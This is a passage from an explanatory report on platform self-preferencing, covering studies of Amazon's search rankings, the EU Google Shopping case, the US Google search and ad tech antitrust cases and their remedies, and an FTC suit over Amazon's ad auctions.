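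The study included fewer than 20 Amazon batteries, so its battery averages depend on a few products. Any company that advertises heavily will also appear more often among sponsored products, and Duracell gained exposure there too. But Amazon sells the advertising space and can reserve some of it for itself. It told Congress that it gives up advertising fees when it does so, and that it bases the decision on what customers will find most helpful. The study is therefore better evidence that Amazon promoted its own brands than that it distorted the recommendations based on customers' behaviour.

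### The ranking regression and what it leaves out

Economists usually look for self-preferencing with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. In its common form, the equation for product *i* in search *s* is:

rank(i, s) = α · own(i) + β · sponsored(i, s) + γ · X(i, s) + μ(s) + ε(i, s)

Rank is the product's position, so a lower number is better. "Own" is 1 for an Amazon brand and 0 for any other. "Sponsored" is 1 for an advertisement and 0 otherwise. X stands for other traits the researcher can observe, such as price, star rating and delivery speed, and γ for their effects. The term μ(s) restricts the comparison to products in the same search, and ε covers everything else. If α, the number of interest, is −4, Amazon's brands appear four places higher than other products with the same observed traits.

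*Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) applied this method to real shopping. In 2022, 184 frequent Amazon customers in the United States installed a browser extension that recorded 3,019 of their searches and 228,281 results. Amazon's brands ranked 6.2 places higher than other products in the same search. The gap fell to 3.8 places when the researchers adjusted for most product traits. Sponsored products ranked about 6.5 places higher than unsponsored ones. Being another well-known brand, such as Heinz or Pampers, made no clear difference to rank, which suggests that brand recognition alone did not explain Amazon's advantage.

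More than a third of the original gap disappeared once the regression included traits such as price and reviews. The rest might also shrink if researchers could include data that Amazon has and they lack. Farronato and colleagues mention click and purchase rates, and return rates and delivery reliability might also matter.

Suppose Amazon moves a product down two places for every percentage point of its return rate, which the researcher cannot see. The estimate of α then combines Amazon's true preference with the effect of the difference in return rates. In general, the estimate equals α + δ · d, where δ is the effect of one unit of the missing trait on rank (2 in this example) and d is the average difference in that trait between Amazon's products and otherwise similar ones.

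| Amazon's true preference for its own products | Amazon's return rate compared with similar products | Effect of returns on its rank | What the regression shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 points lower | 6 places better | Advantage of 6 places |
| 6 places | The same | None | Advantage of 6 places |
| 6 places | 3 points higher | 6 places worse | No advantage |

The first two rows look identical to an outsider, although Amazon favours itself in only one of them. In the third row, Amazon favours itself, but the regression shows no sign of it.

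Controlling for more traits can also make the estimate worse. If a regression controls for Prime eligibility, its estimate of favouritism leaves out the advantage of being in Prime, although the European Commission objected to how sellers qualified for it. Controlling for ratings raises a similar problem, because Amazon adjusts them. Dash and colleagues examined four million reviews of sellers and found that Amazon had struck out more than half of the ratings of three stars or fewer for sellers who used its warehouses. Amazon has a reason to do this, since it takes responsibility for these sellers' delivery problems. It never struck out reviews of sellers who shipped their own goods. The sellers in Amazon's warehouses had the best ratings when the struck-out reviews were excluded, but fell behind the independent shippers in India, the United States and Germany when they were counted.

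### A change in the rankings in 2023

Following the same ranking over time avoids part of this problem. A product's unobserved qualities usually change slowly, so a sudden change in its position probably reflects a change in how Amazon treats it. Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, ran 100 common searches every week on 22 of Amazon's national sites from mid-2023 to March 2024, collecting 8.2 million usable listings. Amazon's brands ranked 24 places higher on average than other products with similar observed traits.

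This figure is much larger than the 3.8 places in the browser study, partly because Waldfogel kept about 150 results per search, while the shoppers saw 76 on average. He also controlled for fewer traits. Several of the 142 other brands he examined, including Kleenex, Sony and Duracell, also ranked far higher than their observed traits would predict. Amazon does not own these brands, so a large gap can arise without ownership. Waldfogel therefore calls his result a rank differential and does not treat it as proof of bias.

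In September 2023, the EU named Amazon a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, which prohibits gatekeepers from favouring their own offers in rankings. About two months later, the advantage of Amazon's brands fell abruptly from around 30 places to around 20, with no similar change for other brands. The appeal of Amazon's products is unlikely to explain the whole of the earlier advantage, because a third of it vanished within weeks.

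But the advantage also shrank outside the EU, and American authorities had sued Amazon in the same September, so the European law may not have been the only cause. The individual Amazon products that Waldfogel followed fell only about two places. Most of the change came from which Amazon products appeared in the results, and their share of listings fell by about a third. Amazon may have changed how it selected products for its search results, or changed its product range.

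### How a ranking by predicted sales can favour its owner

A marketplace can favour its own products even if nobody instructs the algorithm to do so. Suppose Amazon and a rival sell equally good kettles at the same price, and whichever kettle is listed first in search sells 100 units a week while the other sells 40. Amazon promotes its new kettle to first place for one week. If the algorithm then ranks the kettles by the previous week's sales, Amazon's kettle will stay first that week and every week after that. An auditor who searched the code for a rule about Amazon's brands would not find one.

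The algorithm could correct for this by adjusting each kettle's sales for its position, or by swapping the two kettles from time to time. Without such a correction, a temporary advantage from advertising, a label or a flattering rating can become permanent. The owner of a marketplace has more ways than anyone else to create such an advantage. In their study of recommendations, Dash and colleagues warned that clicks and sales that begin with a sponsored placement can later influence the unsponsored lists.

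Amazon denies that its rankings are biased. In a March 2024 compliance report quoted by Waldfogel, the company said that its ranking models do not distinguish between its own products and those of other sellers. It added that it had no incentive to favour itself, because it would lose customers' trust if they could not find what they wanted. *Investigating Nudges toward Related Sellers on E-commerce Marketplaces* (2024) records that Amazon also told Congress that it does not consider profitability when designing the Buy Box algorithm. Both statements about the algorithms could be true of a ranking like the one in the kettle example, and neither would show whether the data that the models learn from already favour Amazon.

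### Would shoppers be better off with a different ranking?

Researchers can also test for bias by examining a ranking's results instead of its inputs. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) call a ranking biased if a different order could have produced a larger weighted total of benefits to shoppers and sellers. One test based on this definition compares sales at the same position. If products in third place normally sell 50 units and Amazon's products in third place sell only 30, Amazon has probably placed its own too high. Sales already reflect the traits that make a product attractive, so researchers don't need to list them all, but they do need sales figures, which platforms rarely share.

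Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, hid Amazon's brands from shoppers on its American site. The shoppers bought similar products instead, and neither searched longer nor moved to other shops. The researchers then used a model to estimate that removing Amazon's brands would reduce consumers' benefit by 5.4% in the short run (5.5% in the paper's revised version). About a tenth of the loss would come from other sellers raising their prices. Moving Amazon's brands down the search results would bring shoppers no gain, because some prefer these brands and benefit from finding them quickly.

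This result weakens the claim that Amazon's rankings hurt shoppers today, but it does not show that the rankings are neutral. A seller can lose sales because of a biased ranking even if the shopper is equally happy with Amazon's product. The estimated loss from removing Amazon's brands is also short-run, so it leaves out any products that discouraged sellers never launch. Fradkin joined Amazon in August 2025. Farronato and colleagues say in a disclosure that they completed the research before then, with funding from Boston University and Harvard Business School.

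## Google Search, its own shopping service and the value of query data

European and American authorities have both won cases about Google Search, but over different conduct. In the European case, Google Shopping, Google put its own price-comparison service at the top of its results and let its algorithms push rival services far down. In the American case, Google paid phone makers and browser companies to make it their default search engine, and a federal judge found that these payments kept other search engines from getting the user data they needed to improve.

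Neither ruling supports the theory behind the other. The European Commission did not accuse Google of exploiting its rivals' private data. In the American case, a group of states claimed that Google had demoted specialised services such as Yelp, but the judge dismissed that claim before trial in 2023 because the states had not shown that the demotion harmed competition in the markets at issue.

### From Foundem's complaint to the final judgment

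A comparison shopping service shows what different shops charge for a product, and usually earns money when a visitor clicks through to one of them. Foundem was a small British service of this kind. In June 2006 its pages dropped far down Google's results, while other search engines still ranked them well. Its founders, Shivaun and Adam Raff, complained to the European Commission in November 2009. Comparing the site's rankings across search engines could reveal the drop but not its cause, since Google might have been applying a stricter standard to every website.

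The Commission opened its investigation in 2010. Google offered commitments three times, according to the law firm Shearman & Sterling. If the Commission had accepted them, the case would have ended in a commitment decision, as Amazon's did. Another law firm, Simmons & Simmons (2017), says that the last offer failed in 2014 and that the Commission issued statements of objections in April 2015 and July 2016.

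On 27 June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for abusing its dominant position. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts that heard the case, largely upheld the decision on 10 November 2021. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal on 10 September 2024, almost fifteen years after the Raffs complained.

### Demotion and prominent display

Google entered the European price comparison market in 2004 with a service called Froogle, which did poorly. The European Commission quotes an internal Google document from 2006: "Froogle simply doesn't work". Google changed how its search engine treated its own service and those of its rivals from January 2008, starting in Germany and the United Kingdom.

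Google showed rival services only as ordinary blue links, which its algorithms ranked like any other website. Some of their criteria worked against comparison sites. The Panda algorithm, for example, demoted sites with little original content, and comparison sites mostly repeat product details written by shops. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page of results.

Google did not apply those algorithms to its own service. Its results appeared at or near the top of the first page, in boxes with pictures and prices. A shopper who searched for a folding kettle might see a row of kettles from Google's service first and have to go to the fourth page to find the highest-ranked rival service.

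Google could defend demoting pages of copied text, which many people dislike, and it could separately defend showing pictures of products, which many people like. The Commission objected to the combination, because Google's own service also relied on product details from shops but was never subject to the demotions. An auditor who examined only the ranking algorithm could have found a reasonable rule about original content and missed that Google's service was exempt from it.

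### What moving a result does to its clicks

The Commission analysed 5.2 terabytes of Google's search results, covering about 1.7 billion queries. On desktop computers, the ten ordinary results on the first page received about 95% of all clicks on ordinary results. The top result received about 35%, and the first result on the second page received about 1%.

A good search engine puts the most relevant page first, and people would click on that page more anyway, so these figures don't prove that position affects clicks. The Commission therefore also relied on experiments that moved results. When the first result moved to third place, it lost about half of its clicks. Its relevance had not changed, so the move must have caused the loss. Comparing the same result in two positions avoids the problem of unobserved product traits in the studies of Amazon's rankings. The experiment moved the result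 only two places near the top, so it does not measure how many clicks a comparison site would lose by moving to the fourth page.

The Commission also followed visits to the comparison services themselves:

| Country | Start of the conduct | Growth in traffic to Google's service | Sudden falls at certain rival sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | January 2008 | 45-fold | 85% |
| Germany | January 2008 | 35-fold | Up to 92% |
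| France | October 2010 | 19-fold | 80% |
| Netherlands | May 2011 | 29-fold | No figure given |
| Spain | May 2011 | 17-fold | No figure given |
| Italy | May 2011 | 14-fold | No figure given |

The growth figures are less informative than they look because Google's service started from a low base, online shopping was growing everywhere, and the British and German figures cover about three more years than the Italian one. The falls in rivals' traffic are better evidence, although they describe selected sites and not the average rival. Shoppers' habits rarely change quickly, so a site that suddenly loses most of its visitors after a demotion probably lost them because of it. The Commission found that other factors could not explain these falls, and that some rivals later recovered part of their traffic but never all of it.

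Google's general counsel gave a different explanation for its rivals' troubles. In *The European Commission decision on online shopping*, Walker (2017) wrote that people usually prefer links that lead directly to a product over links to another site where they must search again. That is plausible and could explain a gradual decline in comparison sites even under a neutral ranking, but it is harder to reconcile with a sudden loss of 85% or more.

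### Google's defence and the legal test

Google mainly argued that the Commission had applied the wrong legal test. It presented the boxes at the top of the page as a separate facility that it had built and had not opened to others. EU law is cautious about forcing a company to share what it has built, because companies would invest less if rivals could use the results. The 1998 *Bronner* judgment concerned a newspaper that wanted to use a competitor's home-delivery network. Under that judgment, refusing access is an abuse only if the facility is indispensable to the rival, the refusal could eliminate all competition from that rival, and the owner has no objective justification.

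The Court of Justice rejected the comparison. Wolters Kluwer's *The End of the Google Shopping Saga* explains that the court treated the boxes as part of the general results page, to which rival services already had access. The dispute was about the terms of that access. Unequal treatment can be an abuse in its own right, so the Commission did not have to meet the *Bronner* conditions. The rivals also said they had never asked for a place in the boxes and that they wanted Google to remove them.

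Google argued too that promoting its own service was competition on the merits. In its press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024), accepted that a dominant company which favours its own products does not, as a general rule, depart from competition on the merits. Whether it does so depends on the market and the circumstances. Three circumstances counted against Google:

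- Comparison services depended on the number of visitors that Google's search engine sent them.
- Users tended to click on the most visible results.
- Those visitors made up a large share of the rivals' traffic, and the rivals could not effectively replace them from other sources.

As with any abuse, the conduct must also be capable of restricting competition. The Court of Justice added that competition on the merits can drive less efficient companies out of the market. A comparison site that loses visitors because people find it less useful has no claim under this test.

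The Commission also found an abuse in the market for general search, but the General Court annulled that finding in 2021 because the Commission had not shown even a potential effect on competition there. The final judgment therefore establishes an abuse only in comparison shopping, and it does not prove that Google unlawfully protected its search engine.

### The auction and the damages claims

The 2017 decision ordered Google to use the same processes and methods to position and display rival comparison services as it used for its own, but left Google to decide how to comply. In September 2017 Google began to let rival services bid for places in its shopping boxes and said that it would run Google Shopping as a separate business that would have to bid in the same way.

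Rivals objected that an auction favors Google Shopping even when the same rules apply to everyone. Suppose a shop will pay 50 cents for each visitor. A rival comparison service that wins with a bid of 40 cents pays 40 to Google and keeps 10. If Google Shopping wins at 40 cents, the payment stays within Google and the parent company keeps the whole 50. A rival that raised its bid to 50 cents would earn nothing, while Google as a group would still earn 50. Requiring Google Shopping to make its own profit limits this advantage, because it then cannot bid everything it earns. But outsiders would need to see its accounts to check this, and even a rival that wins must pay most of its revenue to Google, which had demoted it.

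Google said in 2024 that its approach had worked for seven years and generated billions of clicks for more than 800 comparison services. The Commission monitored the auction but did not adopt a decision on whether it satisfied the order. The number of participating services is weak evidence that the approach worked, because it doesn't measure how much they earn.

Comparison services also sued for the money they had lost. National courts cannot contradict a Commission decision, so these claimants do not have to prove the abuse again, but they must prove how much it cost them. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay about €465 million to the German service Idealo and €107 million to another, Producto. Idealo had asked for at least €3.3 billion, so the court awarded it about a seventh of its claim. Google said it would appeal. The gap suggests how hard it is to work out what a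 company would have earned under a neutral ranking, even when the ranking has been established as unlawful.

### Why a search engine needs other people's searches

The American case began in October 2020, when the US Department of Justice and eleven states sued Google under Section 2 of the Sherman Act. Another group of states and territories sued separately, and the court combined the two suits. After a ten-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements shown beside search results. The department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) quotes his findings at length. The department is a party and chose passages that suit it, but it says Google does not challenge many of these findings of fact.

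Every search produces query data, which record what the user looked for, and click data, which record what they chose, how long they stayed on the results page and whether they came back to try another link. Mehta found that these data improve search at every stage, by helping a search engine decide which websites to index, interpret misspelled words, rank pages and test new features. Better results attract more users, whose searches produce more data and more advertising revenue. The company can use that revenue to pay to be the default on more devices, which brings in still more searches. A search engine with few users gets less data and revenue, which makes it harder to improve its results and attract users.

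A small calculation shows where the extra data matter. Suppose 60% of the people who ask a rare question prefer page A, 40% prefer page B, and everyone clicks the page they prefer. A large search engine receives the question 90 times a year and a small one 6 times, about the ratio of Google's searches to those of Microsoft's Bing. Each engine then ranks the page with more clicks first.

| How often people ask | Large engine correctly picks A | Small engine correctly picks A |
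|---|---|---|
| Rare: 90 clicks against 6 | About 97% of the time | About 54% of the time |
| Common: 90,000 clicks against 6,000 | Practically always | Practically always |

With only six clicks, the small engine often gets a tie or a majority for the wrong page. With 6,000 it has enough data, and the large engine's other 84,000 clicks make no difference. A fifteenfold lead in data can therefore be decisive for questions that few people ask, but it does not make results fifteen times better. Mehta similarly found that even a small amount of data can meaningfully improve a search engine that has little.

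Google trained one of its ranking systems on thirteen months of user data, an amount that Microsoft would have needed more than seventeen years to collect. This finding largely restates the two companies' shares of American searches, nearly 90% and about 6%, and does not measure how much worse Bing's results were.

### How paid defaults kept the data from rivals

Google got these data from its own users, whereas Amazon got data from its rivals by recording its sellers' transactions. Google broke the law in the way it secured so many of its users' searches.

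Most people search through whatever is already on their device, such as the browser's address bar. Google paid browser companies, phone makers and mobile networks a share of its advertising revenue to be the only search engine preset there. In 2021 it paid them $26.3 billion, almost four times all its other search-related costs combined. Apple asked in 2009 and again in 2012 for the freedom to offer other defaults and still receive a share, and Google refused. Android phone makers needed the Google Play app store, and to get it they had to preinstall Google's Chrome browser and put a Google search box on the home screen.

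Users could still switch, but Mehta found that they rarely did, and that many did not know there was a default to change. About half of all American searches were made in places these contracts covered, and each gave Google data that a rival might otherwise have received. Mehta concluded that the contracts denied rivals the scale they needed to compete and discouraged others from trying. Neeva, a search engine founded by a former Google executive, raised the money and built its own index but closed within four years. Mehta attributed the closure only partly to poor distribution, which seems right, since Neeva also charged users a subscription.

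Google argues in its appeal that it won these contracts because Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" the search engine that gave their users the best experience and would earn them the most advertising revenue, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The government replies that even a company with the best product may not shut rivals out of the most efficient route to customers.

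Both sides may be right about the facts. Google had 80% of American searches by 2009, and its quality surely explains some of that. But if quality depends on data and data depend on defaults, the contracts were partly responsible for the superior quality in 2021 that Google cites to justify them. Mehta found that the contracts contributed significantly to Google's monopoly but were not its only cause. He declined to calculate what share of Google's data or revenue came from them, and held that the law did not require it. The judgment is strong evidence that the feedback loop exists and that the defaults contributed to it, but much weaker evidence about the size of the effect.

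### The order to share data

Mehta ruled on remedies on 2 September 2025 and entered the final judgment on 5 December. He prohibited exclusive contracts and limited new contracts to one year, but thought this alone would leave Google with the advantages it had gained. He refused to make Google sell Chrome, and he also refused to ban payments for defaults because he feared this would harm companies that rely partly on them.

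Google must instead share two kinds of data with "Qualified Competitors". The first comes from its search index and, according to FindLaw, includes the addresses of pages Google has visited, the dates on which it added or updated them, and spam scores. Google has to release this data only once. A list of web pages goes out of date quickly, so the release can help a rival start its own index but not maintain it. The second kind records how users interact with results, such as what they click on. Google must release it a limited number of times, with protection for users' privacy. Mehta ordered less sharing than the government had requested, so that both Google and its rivals would still have an incentive to innovate. He left out data about advertisements because he saw too little evidence that sharing it would increase competition.

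Because rivals need time to turn raw data into a better product, Google must also supply them with finished search results and text advertisements for five years, an arrangement called syndication. To keep rivals from simply reselling Google's search results, each may use them for at most 40% of its queries in the first year, and the limit falls after that. In July 2026, the EU imposed its own data-sharing duty under the Digital Markets Act (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*).

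### AI companies as rivals

AI chatbots played little part in the 2024 ruling. By the remedies hearing in 2025, Mehta regarded them as a serious threat to ordinary search engines, and he wanted to stop Google from repeating its conduct with its AI products. Fortune (2025) quotes his view that the size of Google's index gives it an advantage over both small search engines such as DuckDuckGo and AI newcomers such as ChatGPT.

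AI companies can therefore receive the data too. Under the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), a company must meet data security standards, agree to regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show a plan to invest and compete in or with the markets for search or search advertising. It must prove this again every year. Google had asked for yearly checks because a company might obtain the data and then drop its plan to compete, and Mehta agreed that an audit might reveal this too late. He named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that would have no trouble meeting the conditions.

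The government wanted the judgment to cover any product that uses generative AI. Mehta limited it to products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics from a broad range of public information. ChatGPT fits that description, but a shopping assistant that only answers questions about the goods on one marketplace probably does not, even if it runs on the same kind of model.

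The restrictions on Google's contracts extend to its own AI products. Google proposed wording that would have let it offer Google Maps only to phone makers that also installed Gemini, its AI assistant. It pointed out that Gemini had no monopoly and had not been part of the case. Mehta rejected the wording, replying that a remedy may cover conduct of the same type as the violation. According to The Star's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026), Google also objects to sharing its data, arguing that this would expose trade secrets to companies such as OpenAI and that it could not recover them if it later won its appeal.

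### The Technical Committee

The court created a Technical Committee to help the government enforce the judgment, as an earlier court did in the case against Microsoft. MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026) reports that three members, Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd, took office on 21 January 2026. The committee hears complaints about Google and recommends how often Google should release user data, which security standards should apply and which companies should qualify. The government decides who qualifies, after consulting the committee.

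To do this, the committee needs confidential information from Google's rivals, including their plans to compete with Google. Google wanted its lawyers to see everything the committee had considered, so that it could object to recommendations. In an order of 29 May 2026, Mehta gave Google access only to the information that the committee relied on for the important parts of a recommendation, but allowed Google to ask for more. When the committee recommends that a company qualify, Google gets the underlying information only if it believes in good faith that it needs it to decide whether to object. Mehta worried that rivals would otherwise tell the committee less. Anyone who audits a dominant company with the help of its competitors faces the same problem, because the company has a fair claim to answer evidence that its competitors have good reason to keep from it.

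Setting up the arrangement has been slow. On 7 May 2026, Mehta refused to suspend the data sharing during the appeal, partly because the sharing was still months away, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Courthouse News reports that the government must give 45 days' notice before any rival gets access, so Google has time to ask again for a suspension. In August, a status report by the US Department of Justice (2026) and the other parties still listed open questions about who would cover the legal risks of the committee's staff and where its members could work afterwards.

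### Where the appeals stand

The Google Shopping case is final, but the American judgment could still be overturned because Google has appealed against both the finding of liability and the remedies. Google disputes that general search is a separate market, and denies that its contracts with browser companies were exclusive or harmed competition. It also argues that the court should not have ordered it to share data and supply search results, or included AI companies in the remedies.

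The Justice Department and the states filed their own appeals on 3 February 2026, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). They want the appeals court to reconsider a ban on payments for defaults, but they no longer seek the sale of Chrome. The states argue that Google would otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Mehta acknowledged that continued payments might weaken his other remedies, and said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

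Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, but the court had not set a date when the government filed its final brief on 21 October. A reversal on liability would remove the basis for the data sharing. If the appeals court upholds liability, it could still narrow the remedy, because Google challenges the data sharing and the inclusion of AI companies on separate grounds.

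## Hidden rules in auctions and prices at Google and Amazon

Foundem could see that its pages had dropped in Google's results, but not why. Businesses in online advertising auctions see much less. An advertiser knows its own bid and bill, and a publisher knows what it earned, but neither sees the other bids or the rule that set the price. An American court and the European Commission have both ruled that Google unlawfully favoured its own ad exchange in such auctions. Two American suits accuse Amazon of hidden pricing practices, but neither has reached trial.

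### An advertising auction in five steps

When someone opens a news article, an automated auction often decides which advert appears beside it:

1. The page alerts the publisher's ad server, the software that manages its advertising space.
2. The ad server offers the space to one or more ad exchanges, usually with a floor price, the least the publisher will accept.
3. Each exchange invites bids from buying tools, which are programs that bid for advertisers.
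4. Each exchange picks its highest bid, deducts its fee and offers the rest to the publisher.
5. The ad server compares these offers and shows the advert behind the best one.

Google has a product at every stage. Simpson Thacher's *District Court Rules Google Is a Monopolist in Ad Tech* (2025), a law firm's summary of the American ruling, puts the worldwide share of Google's ad server, DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), at 91%. Google's exchange, AdX, had an estimated share of 55% to 65%. Google also runs AdWords, a popular buying tool. It therefore acted for the publishers selling ad space and for many of the advertisers bidding on it, and it owned the exchange where they traded. In an email quoted in the government's complaint, a Google advertising executive compared this to a large bank owning the New York Stock Exchange.

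### Seeing the other bids first

Google gave AdX two privileges at different times. One, called First Look, let AdX buy ad space before other exchanges could bid, as long as its offer beat the floor price. If the floor was €2.00 and AdX offered €2.10, AdX got the space even if a rival exchange would have paid €3.00.

Publishers found a way around this in about 2014, called header bidding. They added code to their pages that collected offers from several exchanges before the ad server chose one. Google responded with Last Look, which let AdX see the best of those offers before making its own.

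Suppose a rival exchange offers €3.00 per thousand views and an advertiser on AdX would pay up to €5.00. In a sealed auction, AdX would have to guess how much to bid. With Last Look, it bids €3.01 and wins. If the rival offers €6.00 instead, AdX lets it win. The rival therefore wins only when AdX's advertisers value the space at less than the rival's bid. The publisher also earns less than it would if AdX had to guess and sometimes bid more than necessary.

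Records of past bids offer a weaker form of the same advantage. Suppose the best rival offer is €2 in half of all auctions, €3 in 40% and €4 in 10%, and the winner pays its own bid. An advertiser who values the space at €5 would do as follows:

| What the bidder knows | Its bid | How often it wins | Average gain per auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that rivals never offer more than €4 | €4.01 | Always | €0.99 |
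| How often rivals make each offer | €3.01 | 90% of the time | €1.79 |
| The rival's offer in this auction | One cent more than the rival | Always | €2.39 |

A company that handles the bids of thousands of advertisers can calculate how often each bid occurs, whereas a single advertiser sees few of its rivals' bids and can only estimate this.

The same records can help a seller set reserve prices, the minimum prices in an auction. Many auctions use a second-price rule, under which the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. If one advertiser bids €5 and the next bids €3, the winner pays €3.01. But if the exchange knows that this advertiser has bid €5 all month, it can set a reserve of €4.80 and collect €1.79 more. The publisher may welcome the higher price, but the advertiser pays more because its past bids revealed how much it valued the space.

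Google's accusers say it used records of past bids to its own advantage, adjusting what its buying tool offered on AdX under a programme called Project Bernanke. The Atlantic magazine sued over the programme in January 2026. The US Department of Justice alleged in its own complaint that another programme, Project Poirot, shifted advertisers' spending away from exchanges that used header bidding to "dry out" those rivals. Neither programme is among the five practices that the American court found anticompetitive.

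### The American judgment

On 17 April 2025, in a case brought by the Department of Justice and 17 states, Judge Leonie Brinkema held that Google had unlawfully monopolised the markets for publishers' ad servers and for ad exchanges. She also held that Google had unlawfully tied its ad exchange, AdX, to its ad server, DFP, because publishers could get real-time bids from AdX only if they used DFP. The five anticompetitive practices were this tie, First Look, Last Look, Dynamic Revenue Share and Unified Pricing Rules. PPC Land's *Court clears path for private damages in Google ad tech cases* (2025) describes the last two.

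Dynamic Revenue Share let AdX lower its fee when another exchange made a high offer. Suppose an advertiser on AdX bids €10 and AdX's fee is 20%, so the publisher would receive €8.00. A rival exchange offers €8.50. AdX cuts its fee to 14%, offers €8.60 and wins. This differed from ordinary fee competition because Google could confine the cuts to auctions where a rival had made a strong offer. According to PPC Land's account of the ruling, Google designed the feature to keep publishers from noticing that other exchanges could earn them more.

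In about 2019, Google introduced Unified Pricing Rules, which stopped publishers from setting a higher floor price for AdX than for other exchanges. Publishers had been setting higher floors for AdX to avoid depending too much on Google. The rules were visible to publishers, who had to follow them. Brinkema found that publishers thought the rules were against their interests but "felt stuck using DFP given its tie to AdX", as quoted in The Sling's *The Harm to Consumers and Sellers from Universal Commerce Protocol*.

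Brinkema wrote that Google's favouring of its own exchange "might have been a permissible design choice" if Google had lacked monopoly power. Google argued that tying the products together reduced fraud, malware and delays, but she regarded these reasons as pretexts. But she rejected the claims that Google's purchases of the advertising companies DoubleClick and Admeld were anticompetitive. She also found that the government had not proved that advertiser networks, including AdWords, formed a separate market.

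In October 2025 Judge Kevin Castel in New York held that Google could not contest most of these findings again in publishers' lawsuits for damages. The publishers still have to prove that the practices cost them money, and how much. Rival exchanges have sued too. PubMatic's *Amended Complaint* (2026) accuses Google of using Last Look to undermine exchanges that took part in header bidding. If an appeals court reverses Brinkema's ruling, Google can ask for relief from judgments based on it.

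### Internal documents and deleted chats

The government had far more evidence than any publisher could have gathered. Before it sued, it obtained nearly three million documents from Google and nearly five million from other companies, and questioned 30 witnesses. Google handed over about two million more documents in four weeks in autumn 2023. The three-week trial included 39 live witnesses and hundreds of exhibits. This evidence allowed Brinkema to decide how Google's rules worked and why Google had adopted them. She concluded that many of the changes made Google's products worse for its customers, and that the only reasonable explanation was that Google intended to deprive rivals of the scale they needed.

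Some of the record was missing because Google's chat system automatically deleted messages after 24 hours, according to a government motion described in Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)* (2025). Employees could turn chat history on or off, and the government filed examples of them asking one another to turn it off before discussing sensitive subjects. One message in 404 Media's *Here's 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence* reads "pls turn off history".

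The government asked Brinkema to draw an adverse inference, that is, to assume that the deleted chats would have hurt Google's case. She wrote that Google's "systematic disregard" of the rules on preserving evidence "may well be sanctionable" (quoted in Edelman, *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*), but she imposed no sanction because Google had already lost on the remaining evidence. In a Department of Justice (2025) press release, the head of the antitrust division said that Google had destroyed information "that exposed its illegal conduct". Brinkema made no such finding about what the chats contained. In a case with less surviving evidence, the decision to draw an adverse inference could determine the outcome.

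### Different remedies for similar conduct

On 5 September 2025, the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion. It found that Google was dominant in ad servers for publishers and in buying tools for advertisers, and had used both to favour its exchange, AdX, since at least 2014. DFP gave AdX the value of the best rival bid in advance, and Google's buying tools mostly avoided other exchanges. Brinkema had rejected the market that included AdWords, so the two rulings overlap most on the ad server and on Last Look. Google said it would appeal the Commission's decision.

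The Commission took the preliminary view that only selling part of the business would end Google's conflict of interest. Google proposed changes to its products instead. A year later the American court refused to order a sale, which *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts with the Commission's view.

In her order of 2 September 2026, Brinkema rejected a sale of AdX and a possible later sale of the rest of DFP. She also refused to make Google publish the code of DFP's final auction, as PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026) reports. With that code, outsiders could have read the rule that picks the winner, but they would still have needed the bids to check a particular result.

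Google must instead make DFP work with other exchanges as it does with AdX, and share real-time data with them. AdWords may not direct bids to Google's own exchange unless this serves the advertiser's goals. A monitor and a technical committee will check compliance for six years, though the plaintiffs had asked for fifteen. In *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, Montoya (2026) criticizes the outcome, partly because the data-sharing orders do not cover DV360, Google's buying tool for large advertisers. She writes that Brinkema thought a break-up too complex and expected data sharing and interoperability to achieve the same result. Brinkema also considered that AI might disrupt the display advertising market.

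The plaintiffs' proposed judgment, submitted by the US Department of Justice in November 2025, would also have barred Google from bringing back First Look or Last Look. After the court unsealed Brinkema's opinion, the department praised the remedies but did not rule out appealing her refusal to order a sale, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Google had already said in 2025 that it planned to appeal the finding of liability.

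### Amazon's "invented auction participant"

Amazon auctions ad placements in its search results. On 31 August 2026, the FTC and 22 states sued it, alleging that it overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion (Law360, *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*). The suit relies on consumer protection law, so they must prove that Amazon treated advertisers deceptively or unfairly, but they don't have to prove that it is a monopolist.

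For years, Amazon told advertisers that it ran second-price auctions. In February 2024, the head of an advertising client asked the head of Amazon Ads whether a $5 bid would cost him $5 if his competitors bid between $1.50 and $2. PPC Land's *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon over 20 billion in hidden ad* (2026) quotes the reply that someone who bids $2.00 against a next-highest bid of $1.00 "pay[s] $1.01". The client then bid $5 on every keyword.

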